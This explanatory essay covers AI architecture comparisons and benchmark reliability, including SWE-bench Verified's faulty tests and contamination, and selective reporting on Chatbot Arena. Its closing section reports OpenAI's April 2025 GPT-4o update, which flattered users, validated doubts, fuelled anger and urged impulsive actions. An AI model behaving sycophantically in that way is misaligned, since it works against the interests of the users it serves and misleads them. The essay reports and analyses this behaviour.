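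A fixed-size state of m bits can take only 2ᵐ values, so it cannot record every possible list of more than m bits. Transformers, which have a fixed number of layers, instead do badly when an answer depends on a long chain of updates, each acting on the result of the last. Merrill and colleagues trained small networks on both kinds of problem. When the task was to retrieve one bit from a list of 128, the recurrent network was right 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and the transformer was nearly perfect. Only the transformer failed on long chains of updates. A *hybrid*, which alternates the two kinds of layer, did both tasks almost perfectly.

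### Was the switch from LSTMs justified?

Gundlach and colleagues tested the switch directly, eight years after it began. They trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same web text, in sequences of 128 tokens. For each design, they tried eight learning rates at each of eleven sizes in short runs, then fitted a formula to set the rate for the full runs. They took 1.9 as the loss that no model can avoid and fitted

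loss − 1.9 = A × C⁻ᵇ

to the best results at each level of compute. The exponent b was 0.093 for transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs.

The transformer's advantage therefore depends on scale. To reach a loss of 5.3, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute, and to reach 4.4 it needed 29 times as much. With these exponents, each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by

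10^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ 2.4.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer's advantage was about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels. At 2023 levels, they estimate it was 352-fold, even for an older style of transformer sized by OpenAI's mistaken rule.

The 2023 figure is a long extrapolation, because the 2023 budget is some 65,000 times that of their largest runs, which took about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations by the 6ND rule. They estimate that better algorithms improved efficiency by a factor of 3,360 between 2012 and 2023, and they attribute most of that gain to this switch. Changing the gap between the exponents by up to a quarter either way puts the total anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even when the curve is fixed to match the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations.

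The other worry is that the LSTMs were poorly tuned. The team started from the LSTM recipe of Melis and colleagues but checked its dropout settings, which had been suited to tiny datasets. A small LSTM reached a loss of 5.9 without dropout and 6.5 with it, so copying the old settings would have exaggerated the transformer's lead. The team kept another inherited setting, which propagated the LSTM's gradients back through only 32 tokens at a time. They found very little published work on scaling LSTMs, and concede that full hyperparameter searches at every size might improve the LSTM's scaling exponent.

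Two results suggest that better tuning would not close the gap. When the team reverted four components of their transformer to older versions, its exponent fell only from 0.093 to 0.089, so the advantage does not come from those later refinements. Kaplan and colleagues had also found in 2020 that LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a text about as well as transformers did, but fell behind on later ones. A transformer can benefit little from that advantage in sequences of 128 tokens. The evidence that developers were right to abandon the plain LSTM is fairly good, and much better than the evidence for any exact multiple.

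But it does not count against recurrence in general. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared transformers with a redesigned LSTM, using models of 80 million to 7 billion parameters and 2 billion to 2 trillion tokens. The new design consistently reached a lower loss for the same compute. One of the researchers, Sepp Hochreiter, co-invented the original LSTM, so the team was testing its own method and had a reason to favour it. Still, anyone who concluded in 2018 that recurrent networks were finished was generalising from an old design.

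### How a lead can sustain itself

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) uses its title to describe cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Transformers could be an example, since they keep a GPU busy while an LSTM leaves much of it idle. However, GPU speed does not explain the transformer's lead in the experiment by Gundlach and colleagues, who counted operations rather than hours. A developer who switched from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 would have needed fewer operations for the same performance and would also have run them faster.

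The hardware lottery may matter more for the transformer's successors. Hooker argued that specialised chips make it increasingly hard to leave the main path of research. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies this argument to chips built around transformers, which might hold back text diffusion models, which refine a whole passage at once instead of writing it token by token. But *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023), responding to Hooker, pointed out that researchers can also influence hardware by writing algorithms for chips that are not yet common, which helps create a market for them.

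Software also ties developers to the transformer. Many researchers load models with a library called Transformers. When Merrill and colleagues wanted to test two older models built largely on recurrence, the library's latest version broke both, so they had to use earlier releases. Companies that serve models to the public face larger obstacles. They save money by reusing the computation for text a model has already processed, and by using a small model to draft tokens that the large one checks. Engineers have refined these techniques for full attention and have to rework them for models that use a recurrent state.

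Transformers also benefit from training recipes refined over years of trial and error, which researchers often have to reuse for new architectures. Similar unequal tuning inflated claims for new optimisers, but here it favours the established method.

### Hybrids against transformers

Merrill and colleagues, most of them at the Allen Institute for AI, built Olmo Hybrid to closely resemble Olmo 3, an open transformer with about 7 billion parameters. Three quarters of Olmo 3's layers attend only to the last 4,096 tokens, and the hybrid replaces these with Gated DeltaNet layers. Both models trained on about 6 trillion tokens with mostly the same settings, which the team had chosen for the transformer. The hybrid matched Olmo 3's accuracy on MMLU with 49% fewer tokens and its loss on web text with 35% fewer.

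At the end of this training, the hybrid was ahead in mathematics (27.0 to 23.3) but behind in programming (17.1 to 19.6). After a further stage on selected data it led in both, but this comparison is less clean because the team used a newer mixture of data and doubled the batch size. The largest reported gain was on RULER, a test of finding and combining information in long texts, where the hybrid scored 85.0 at 64,000 tokens and Olmo 3 scored 70.9. However, the team had used a newer method to adapt the hybrid to long texts. With Olmo 3's method the hybrid scored 76.9, so the architecture accounts for about 6 of the 14 points.

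The team also trained smaller models that differed only in architecture. The scores below are in bits per byte, a form of loss, so lower is better.

| Design | 60 million | 760 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 1.155 | 0.747 | 0.682 |
| Gated DeltaNet only | 1.080 | 0.722 | 0.677 |
| Mamba-2 only | 1.146 | 0.750 | 0.718 |
| Three Gated DeltaNet layers to one of attention | 1.077 | 0.717 | 0.669 |
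| Three Mamba-2 layers to one of attention | 1.130 | 0.732 | 0.698 |

The hybrid with Mamba-2 beat the transformer at 760 million parameters but lost to it at 1 billion, so the type of recurrent layer matters as much as the decision to mix it with attention. The better hybrid's lead over the transformer fell from 7% to 2% between those sizes, even though the hybrids had somewhat more parameters than transformers of the same nominal size.

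Merrill and colleagues forecast that the hybrid's advantage will grow with scale, with the transformer needing 1.3 times as many training tokens as the hybrid at 1 billion parameters and 1.9 times as many at 70 billion. The forecast comes from formulas that give each design its own exponent, although there was not enough data to show that the exponents differ. Their 95% interval for the difference in loss at 10²² operations runs from 0.14 in the hybrid's favour to 0.06 against it. The hybrid still finished ahead in the 7-billion-parameter run, which is better evidence that its lead lasts.

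They also have a theory of why hybrids learn faster, and part of it failed a test. A Gated DeltaNet layer updates its state S by

new S = α × old S × (I − 2βkkᵀ) + vkᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix and α and β are between 0 and 1. The update multiplies whatever the layer had stored under the key k by α(1 − 2β), then adds the new value v. If β is more than one half, this factor is negative and the stored number changes sign, so a single number can record whether someone has left a switch on or off after many flips. An earlier version has β in place of 2β, and its stored numbers can only shrink. According to the theory, models that can express more kinds of computation should learn more from each token. Without sign changes, the small hybrid's accuracy on the longest chains of updates dropped from nearly perfect to 36%. As a language model with 1 billion parameters, however, the hybrid scored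 0.667 without them and 0.669 with them. The team acknowledges the apparent conflict and suggests that some other property of the layer may explain its success.

*Kimi Linear*, by Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company Moonshot AI, compared a hybrid model to one with full attention. Both had 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active for each token, and were trained with the same recipe on 1.4 trillion tokens. The hybrid did better on every task the team evaluated. It cut the store of keys and values by up to 75% and produced text up to six times as fast when the context was a million tokens long. On one benchmark, full attention scored 47.2, a hybrid with Gated DeltaNet scored 47.9, and the hybrid with Moonshot's own recurrent layer scored 51.0. Most of that gain therefore came from the new layer rather than from combining layer types.

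Later interpretability research gives some idea of how the layers work together. According to *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026), the linear layers help build the query, and the full-attention layers then use it to look up the information.

Moonshot AI then used the design in Kimi K3, a far larger hybrid model with 2.8 trillion parameters, which the company ranked behind only the strongest closed models (*Kimi K3*, 2026). It has 69 recurrent layers and 24 with full attention, according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. In K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot released in November 2026, those 24 layers attend to at most 2,048 selected earlier tokens at each step. Another developer has adopted Moonshot's recurrent layer, which makes up 34 of the 45 layers in GLM-5.3-Flash, as Li Na (2026) reported in *Kimi 和 DeepSeek，为什么出现在同一张模型架构图里？*. Moonshot says K3 turns compute into performance about 2.5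 times as efficiently as its predecessor, but this figure combines the effects of many changes, so it doesn't show how much the architecture contributed.

### A company that went back

MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had released a hybrid and then returned to full attention for its M2 model in October 2025. Haohai Sun, who led the model's initial training, gave the reasons in a blog post, *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* The earlier hybrid had matched full attention on MMLU and three other standard benchmarks, but at a larger scale it was clearly worse at reasoning that combines several pieces of information. The team devised a test for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to catch up. But Sun admits that nobody knew whether the test would still track real performance in an even larger model, or whether there were other weaknesses that no one had looked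 for.

MiniMax also tried replacing some full attention with attention to nearby tokens only. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports many such variants, some trained on trillions of tokens, and all of them did worse than full attention at retrieval and multi-step reasoning. The difference was easy to miss in shorter texts. Raschka, in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*, cites two RULER tasks on which both designs scored 99 at 32,000 tokens. On a word-extraction task at 128,000 tokens, full attention scored 90 and the variant 72.

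Other developers have had better results with similar designs. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that combines attention to nearby tokens with full attention. This design matched or beat full attention alone after the developers let each attention head learn to ignore every token when none was useful. Sun denies that this detail explains MiniMax's failure, and the company had tried a related fix. MiniMax more likely failed because it converted a model partway through training. Sun thinks the model's ways of retrieving distant information had formed early and later training could hardly change them.

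Some conversions succeed. *On-Policy Attention Linearization* (2026) describes a method for converting finished transformers into hybrids with three recurrent layers for every full-attention layer. The converted models kept their reasoning and long-text abilities and needed about a quarter of the memory at 128,000 tokens. If this works for large models, a developer could try a hybrid without paying for a complete training run, making the commitment to transformers much easier to undo.

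MiniMax has not settled on full attention. VentureBeat reported in 2026 that the company's next model, M3, would attend to only part of the earlier text.

### Failing in the same places

Concentration can also do harm that comparing average scores would not reveal. Suppose five employers each use a screening program that wrongly rejects 20% of good applicants. If the errors are independent, the chance that all five reject a good applicant is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. If all five programs rest on the same model and make the same errors, the chance is 20%. Each program has the same error rate in both cases, so testing them one at a time would not show the difference.

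In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), Rishi Bommasani and many colleagues at Stanford warned that many products adapt the same few large models, so they may inherit the same flaws and treat the same people badly everywhere. The researchers call this *homogenisation* and do not think it inevitable. In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Bommasani and others tested part of the argument and found that systems appear more likely to fail the same people when they share training data. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises a related result by Kleinberg and Raghavan, that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker separately and still leave everyone worse off than noisier, independent judgements would.

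It is less clear how much of this comes from a shared architecture. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found, on three datasets, that more accurate models tend to make similar mistakes, as do models with the same developer, architecture or size. But most of the evidence concerns shared data and shared models, and a hybrid trained on the same web pages as a transformer may well repeat its errors. Comparing Olmo 3 with Olmo Hybrid would be a good test, since they differ mainly in architecture. If they fail on the same questions nearly as often as two transformers do, changing the architecture would offer little protection against shared errors.

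### The case for concentrating

When everyone uses one design, an improvement by one group helps all the others. *Beyond Moore's Law* raises concerns but acknowledges that concentrating on what current hardware does well can speed up progress, as it did when neural networks moved to GPUs. A shared design also makes results easier to compare. Porian and colleagues could trace the error in OpenAI's scaling rule because both sides of that dispute had trained the same kind of network. If every laboratory had used its own architecture, a wrong exponent might have been mistaken for a feature of one design.

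Hybrids also build heavily on this shared work. Olmo Hybrid kept Olmo 3's overall structure and most of its training recipe, but replaced some attention layers with recurrent layers. But designs that fit into a transformer are much easier to try than designs that need different software or chips, so the record of successful alternatives is biased towards designs similar to the transformer.

Developers can commit to the transformer and still explore alternatives. By the 6ND rule, Merrill and colleagues used about 2 × 10²¹ operations to train seven small models of each design, less than 1% of the compute for the 7-billion-parameter model. A developer could test several alternatives with a few per cent of its compute. But small trials can make an alternative look better or worse than it would at a larger scale. MiniMax's problem appeared only at a larger scale, and Gundlach and colleagues warn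 that some methods may look worse than the standard one in small models and better in large ones.

### Telling merit from lock-in

A design may lead because it is better or because everyone has prepared for it. These explanations predict different results in the same experiments:

| Experiment | If the design leads on merit | If the field is locked in |
|---|---|---|
| Tune the newcomer equally hard at several sizes | The lead remains | The lead shrinks or reverses |
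| Count operations instead of hours or cost | The lead remains | The lead shrinks or reverses |
| Write good software for the newcomer | It still costs more for the same quality | The difference in cost disappears |

The transformer still outperforms the plain LSTM when researchers account for the number of operations, and has done so after a moderate amount of tuning. But models built only from attention layers lost to hybrids in both Olmo's and Moonshot's comparisons, even though Olmo's hybrid mostly used the transformer's settings. MiniMax's objection was partly about missing software. Moonshot wrote some of that software, including a way to reuse earlier computation, and contributed it to a public project, so the next developer will not have to write it again. The commitment to the transformer looks more like mild lock-in than a result of the transformer's merit, and it began to weaken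 once a few companies took on the extra work.

The poor multi-step reasoning that MiniMax found is harder to dismiss. Moonshot's matched models had 3 billion active parameters, compared with almost 10 billion in M2, so they may have been too small to show this weakness. A decisive test would require training a hybrid and a full-attention model from scratch at M2's size, on the same data but with separate tuning, and then evaluating both on long-text reasoning tasks that neither team had used during development.

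## Public benchmarks and leaderboards: what a higher score shows

Unseen tasks, like those needed to settle the argument about hybrids, are scarce. Most published scores come from public benchmarks, whose questions anyone can download and on which developers compete for higher scores. A score can rise because the model is more capable, as customers and investors assume, but also because the answers were in the training data or because the developer tried many versions and published the best. SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, became a new standard, but its own publisher abandoned it eighteen months later.

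### Making a test out of old repairs

The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from GitHub, a website where programmers share code and publicly list reported faults, called issues. Each task starts from an issue that somebody has already fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to change the code so that a set of hidden tests passes. Some of these tests failed before the human fix and passed afterwards. The others passed both times, and they check that the model has not broken anything else.

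SWE-bench's tasks are real and a computer can mark them, a rare combination. But the original programmers wrote the tests to check their own repairs, not other people's. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a task in which the software ignored a setting that users could choose. To pass, a model had to produce a warning in the exact words the programmers chose in a discussion the model could not see.

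OpenAI therefore had 93 software developers check 1,699 of the tasks. Three developers reviewed each task, and OpenAI dropped it if any of them found a serious flaw. The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject a valid repair. In all, 68.3% failed the check. OpenAI and the SWE-bench team published 500 of the remaining tasks as SWE-bench Verified.

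GPT-4o, an OpenAI model of the time, solved 33.2% of the new set and 16% of the old one. Some of the difference could have come from a larger share of easy tasks in the new set, so OpenAI also compared scores on tasks of similar estimated difficulty. Scores rose within those groups too, as would be expected if the filter had removed impossible tasks. OpenAI thought the filter was probably too strict, and a rough calculation supports this. The 31.7% of tasks that the filter kept would account for about 10.5 of GPT-4o's 16 points on the old set, so the model must have solved about 8% of the discarded tasks to score the rest.

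The score also depends on the scaffold, the program around the model that lets it search files, edit them and run code. On a smaller version of SWE-bench, GPT-4 scored from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the scaffold. When two companies test their models with different scaffolds, their scores are not a controlled comparison of the models.

### Why OpenAI stopped reporting the score

By early 2026 the best published score was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. The gain of 30 tasks out of 500 is about 2.3 standard errors if we treat the two results as independent, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. In February, however, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it would stop reporting the score, and urged other developers to do the same.

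OpenAI had audited 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand details that a correct repair does not need | 35.5% | The tests load a function by a name that the issue never mentions |
| Tests check for things the description leaves out | 18.8% | The original repair fixed three issues, and the model sees only one of them |
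| Other faults | 5.1% | |

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that OpenAI chose because a good model had trouble with them. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. Epoch AI, a research group, had earlier estimated that 5 to 10% of the tasks were faulty, reasoning that the projects' maintainers had accepted every repair and that three people had checked every task. Epoch AI now labels its *SWE-bench Verified* results page "Flawed".

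Even 16.4% may be too low. OpenAI looked for faults mainly where a model had failed, so it would tend to miss tests loose enough to accept a wrong repair, because those count as successes.

If nobody could solve the 82 tasks from the description and the code alone, the highest fair score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the record. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

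### Answers in the training data

*Contamination* is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. It is hard to avoid with SWE-bench because the issues, their fixes and the discussions of both are on public websites that developers use to train models. In one of the 31 suspicious cases, the hidden tests required a setting called `edit_only` that was not clearly requested in the issue. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included a recollection that the project, Django, had added this setting around version 4.1.

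A programmer who knew Django well might have remembered the same thing, and that knowledge is useful to someone working on Django. But it doesn't help a company that wants a model to repair its private code, because there is no published repair for the model to have memorized.

To see how far the problem went, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question a version of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task. GPT-5 was given the correct repair and had 15 turns to draw out details. All three could reproduce the human repair or specific wording from the description for some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash produced details of both the fault and the repair from only a task's identification number.

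A questioner with the answer may reveal part of it. OpenAI used a second model to check for this and had people review the examples it published. It did not publish the share of tasks each model had memorized, or how many points memorization added to any score. OpenAI says models that had seen a problem were more likely to solve it, but gives no figure. There is strong evidence that contamination exists, but much weaker evidence of how large its effect is. A developer therefore cannot simply subtract that effect from a score, and if some models memorized more than others, their ranking may also be wrong.

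OpenAI had already warned in 2024 that the tasks were probably in the training data of large models trained on internet text. It now recommends a newer test, SWE-bench Pro. When OpenAI questioned models about that test, it found fewer and milder cases of contamination, and no model reproduced a complete fix. It also favours benchmarks that experts write privately. Private questions are less likely to end up in training data, but outsiders have to trust the people who hold them.

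### The best of 27

Chatbot Arena avoids a fixed set of questions. Since 2023, visitors to its website have typed in whatever they like, read answers from two unnamed models and voted for the better one. The operators convert the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that people also use to rank players in games. On the usual scale, model A beats model B with probability

1/(1 + 10^((score of B − score of A)/400)).

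A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the votes. A lead of 20 points means winning about 53%.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed records of about 2 million of these contests and found that some developers had tested many unreleased versions of a model on the site and published a score for only one. Meta tested 27 versions in the run-up to releasing Llama 4, and Google tested 10. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, a smaller company that competes on the Arena, and they began the study because they thought the site was showing their model too rarely.

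Suppose that all 27 versions are equally good and that their measured scores differ only by chance, following a bell curve. Let Φ(z) be the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard errors above its centre. The probability that all 27 scores stay below that point is Φ(z)²⁷. It equals one half when

Φ(z) = 0.5^(1/27) ≈ 0.975,

which gives z ≈ 1.95. The best of the 27 is therefore as likely as not to score at least 1.95 standard errors above its true level, and on average it scores 2.0 above. Keeping the best of many training runs inflates a result in the same way.

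Singh and colleagues tried a small version on the real site, submitting the same model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. The 95% intervals extended about 21 points to either side, which implies a standard error of about 11. With that much noise, the highest-scoring of 27 identical models would appear about 22 points better than it is.

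### How much luck, and how much improvement?

LMArena, which runs the site, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two scores had overlapping intervals and differed only by ordinary noise. This is correct, but a developer who publishes the better of two scores exploits that noise.

LMArena also disputed the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues had simulated it, and their paper reports a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another. As LMArena pointed out, the result depends on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. LMArena itself estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. That is plausible, because chance alone would give the best of 50 equal versions a gain of about 14 points. After 3,000 votes, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 0.9 percentage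 points, or about 6 points on the Arena's scale, and the best of the 50 would score about 2.25 standard errors too high.

LMArena added that the bias disappears as people vote on the released model. New votes are free of the bias, so if the score combines n votes from before the choice with m from afterwards, a share n/(n + m) of it remains. The company promised that whenever a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would label the scores "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in. With 3,000 earlier votes, 60% of the bias would remain when the label was removed, unless LMArena discarded those votes. Readers also pay most attention to a new model in its first days, when it has few new votes.

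In practice the versions differ in quality, so picking the best one brings some real improvement. Suppose their true scores have a standard deviation of 15 points and the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 11 points. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(15² + 11²) ≈ 18.6 points, and the best of 27 versions scores about 37 points above the average. On average, 15²/(15² + 11²), or 65%, of that lead reflects real quality, so about 24 of the 37 points are improvement and 13 are luck.

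LMArena argued that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. A model chosen by its LMArena score is better only at what the site's visitors vote for, which may not be what other users need. Willison (2025) quotes a statement from LMArena that the version of Llama 4 Maverick Meta submitted for ranking was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena said that Meta should have made this clearer, and it added the publicly released version to the site.

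Singh and colleagues found something similar when they trained models on conversations from the Arena. Raising the share of this data from 0 to 70% increased a model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 Arena prompts, but helped little on other tasks. LMArena objected that ArenaHard uses a language model as the judge instead of human votes. Singh and colleagues had noted that ArenaHard and the Arena rank models in almost the same order. That agreement may not hold for models trained to do well on one of them, so the size of the gain on the Arena itself is uncertain.

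Singh and colleagues also estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data. LMArena answered that any developer could test as many versions as the site could hold, and that its policy had been public since March 2024. The programmer Simon Willison thought the Arena's first reply had missed the main point, that the scores of rejected versions stay unpublished. Singh and colleagues proposed publishing all of these scores and limiting each developer to perhaps three versions at a time. Publishing the scores would be enough to let readers correct for the number of attempts. Medical journals require researchers to register trials in advance for a similar reason.

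### Tests of abilities that nobody has defined

Even a clean, fully reported score is of little use if nobody can say which ability it measures. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed how benchmark designers deal with this problem. They searched 46,114 papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 and found 2,189 that mentioned benchmarks and language models. A language model narrowed these to 522. From those, 29 experts selected 445 papers that introduced a benchmark, and they answered a standard list of questions about each paper.

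Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined the ability they meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, so only about 41% of the benchmarks had a definition that most researchers would accept. Only 16.0% of the papers used any statistical test or estimate of uncertainty to compare models. In the other 84%, a reader could not tell from the paper whether a two-point lead was due to chance. Just over half offered some evidence that the test measured what its name suggested. Fewer than a tenth used complete real-world tasks, as SWE-bench does.

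These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers read 46 of the papers, and their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies publish outside conferences.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Designers should define the ability being tested, avoid testing other abilities along with it, choose representative tasks, and state the limits of any questions they reuse. They should also check for contamination, report uncertainty, study the mistakes models make, and explain why the test is a valid measure of something important. One example is AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems therefore use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score would not predict how well the model handles larger numbers.

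A designer can follow most of this advice before publication, but analyzing mistakes is harder to do early. The experts who checked SWE-bench Verified in 2024 looked for the kinds of fault that OpenAI found in 2026, but they missed at least 82 cases. Models in 2024 failed most of the tasks, so engineers had no short list of suspicious failures to examine until models could solve nearly all the other tasks.

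### Do tests with the same name agree?

Psychologists have long had to measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality traits. Two of the ways they check their tests require only the scores. *Convergent validity* means that tests of the same thing give similar results, and *discriminant validity* means that tests of different things agree less. For example, two thermometers should agree closely with each other and less closely with a barometer.

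Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied both ideas to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. They grouped the benchmarks by the ability each was supposed to measure, such as reasoning or the refusal of dangerous requests, and set aside eight that were too easy or too sensitive to the format of the answer. For every pair of the remaining 48, they calculated how similarly the two benchmarks ranked the models. With n models and no ties, this rank correlation is

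ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If one test puts five models in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and another gives the same models ranks 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, then Σd² is 4 and ρ is 0.8. Identical rankings give 1, and opposite ones give −1.

Capability tests converged well but did not discriminate. A reasoning benchmark agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as closely as with other reasoning benchmarks. Many safety tests did not even converge, and correlations between tests in the same group, whether for bias, refusal or the detection of unsafe content, were often close to zero or negative. Desai and colleagues do not conclude that these tests are bad, since "bias" may cover several unrelated things. But a company that reports a good result on one bias test has told its customers little about how the model would do on another.

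The way a test is marked also affected the rankings. Benchmarks graded by a language model tended to rank models similarly, whatever they were supposed to measure. In a statistical comparison, a shared format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject.

The widely used bias test BBQ ranked models more like a reasoning test than a bias test. In a typical question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer "John" because it stereotypes men as strong or because it reasons badly. BBQ accuracy can therefore rise as models get better at reasoning, even if their stereotypes don't change. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new commercial model.

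The capability tests may also have failed to distinguish between capabilities because the models varied so much in size. The open models in the sample ranged from 0.5 to 685 billion parameters, and larger models tend to be better at everything. Similarly, height and vocabulary would correlate strongly among children aged 5 to 15 because both increase with age, even though they are different traits. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove such a general factor.

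Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tried to separate the effect of model size from specific abilities. The usual statistical method for inferring abilities from benchmark scores produced a dominant factor that mostly reflected the number of parameters. Kearns instead used a statistical model in which size influences abilities, and abilities influence scores with some measurement error. It fitted the data better, and it predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the fitting more accurately than a rival method based on scaling laws. This suggests that researchers can recover more specific abilities from benchmark scores, but only with results from many language models of known size, and companies do not usually publish the size of their best models.

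### Rankings that outlast the scores

A general factor makes separate abilities harder to measure, but it should make rankings more stable. If some models are better at nearly everything, even a mediocre test will tend to rank them first. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt bases a defence of benchmarks on the stability of rankings. He calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" (quoted in Quanta Magazine, *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art*, 2026). His book, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2026), appeared that October.

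Hardt sets out the argument in an essay with the same title for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. He accepts nearly all the complaints, including that researchers tune their models to the test. Machine learning researchers also put test questions on the internet, although statisticians had advised keeping them private. The field still made rapid progress, with much of the competition organised around benchmarks such as ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs.

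His explanation is that rankings carry over to new data much better than scores do. Researchers built a dataset called ImageNot, which matched ImageNet in size but was otherwise as different as they could make it, and trained the important network designs of the ImageNet period on it from scratch. The designs ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet. Their ImageNet accuracies would have been poor predictors of their accuracies on ImageNot, because accuracy changes even between similar datasets.

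Those experiments gave every design the same training data. Language models are trained on different and mostly undisclosed text, and Hardt says that the old stability does not extend to them. A worse model may score higher because it was better prepared for the test, so he recommends training every model on the same practice material just before the test. When researchers have done this, different benchmarks have ranked the models much more similarly. This is harder with a commercial model whose parameters are secret.

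Combining many tasks into one ranking causes a further problem. Suppose a leaderboard gives a model one point for each rival it beats on each task:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A and B entered | A, B | A, B | B, A | A 2, B 1 |
| C and D added | A, B, C, D | A, B, C, D | B, C, D, A | A 6, B 7 |

Hardt reports that adding weak models to popular benchmarks can change the order of the leaders. For example, model A might lead model B until two weaker models enter, after which B leads, even though neither A nor B has changed its answers.

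*Compass and certificate*, an essay from the Stanford AIMS Lab, distinguishes two ways of reading a benchmark score. Defenders of benchmarks treat the score as a compass, which only has to point towards the better model, while critics object to treating it as a certificate that a model has reached some level. Hardt's evidence supports using scores as a compass, which may be all a researcher needs when choosing between two designs.

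Someone deciding whether to rely on a model needs to know how accurate it will be in use. A hospital, for example, needs to know how often the model will be wrong with its own patients, and a ranking against other models does not show that. High scores on medical exams have not reliably predicted how well people do when they use a model for advice. Accuracy levels also carry over from benchmarks to new settings less well than rankings do.

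### How fast a result goes out of date

A score applies to particular models at a particular time, and for language models it soon goes out of date. *Humanity's Last Exam*, by Phan and colleagues, introduced a benchmark of very hard questions from many academic subjects in January 2025. The best model at the time scored 8% on the full set. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

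The newer model had tools, so the two figures do not isolate the improvement in the model itself, though the combined result is the relevant one for a user who has the same tools. The 8% describes systems nearly two years old, so it is poor evidence that AI today cannot answer expert questions. SWE-bench scores also rose quickly, from 33.2% for GPT-4o in August 2024 to a record 80.9% by February 2026. At that speed, the models in a careful benchmark study can be out of date before the study is finished.

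The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, which made Humanity's Last Exam, have since issued a refined version with 1,000 questions, called HLE-Diamond. Scores on it are not directly comparable with scores on the original, just as GPT-4o's 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified was not comparable with its 16% on the older set. Claude Opus 5.5 had already reached 68% on HLE-Diamond by October 2026, according to *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5*.

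## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: a release that passed its tests

A company with hundreds of millions of users can test a new model on them instead of relying on benchmark questions. In an *A/B test*, it gives the new version to one random group of users and the old version to another, then compares the results. The users ask their own questions, so the test cases resemble those the model will receive after release. As in a drug trial, random assignment helps ensure that the groups are comparable. In April 2025, OpenAI ran such a test on an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The result was favourable, and OpenAI released the update, but it began withdrawing it four days later.

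The fault was *sycophancy*, which means flattering users or agreeing with them against their interest. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, gives an example. When one user mockingly proposed a café that served soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". OpenAI wrote that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

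### What changed in training

OpenAI published two explanations, a brief one on 29 April, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and a fuller one on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In the last stage of training an update, the model writes answers, a program rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The rating combines several *reward signals*, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The result depends on both the signals and their weights.

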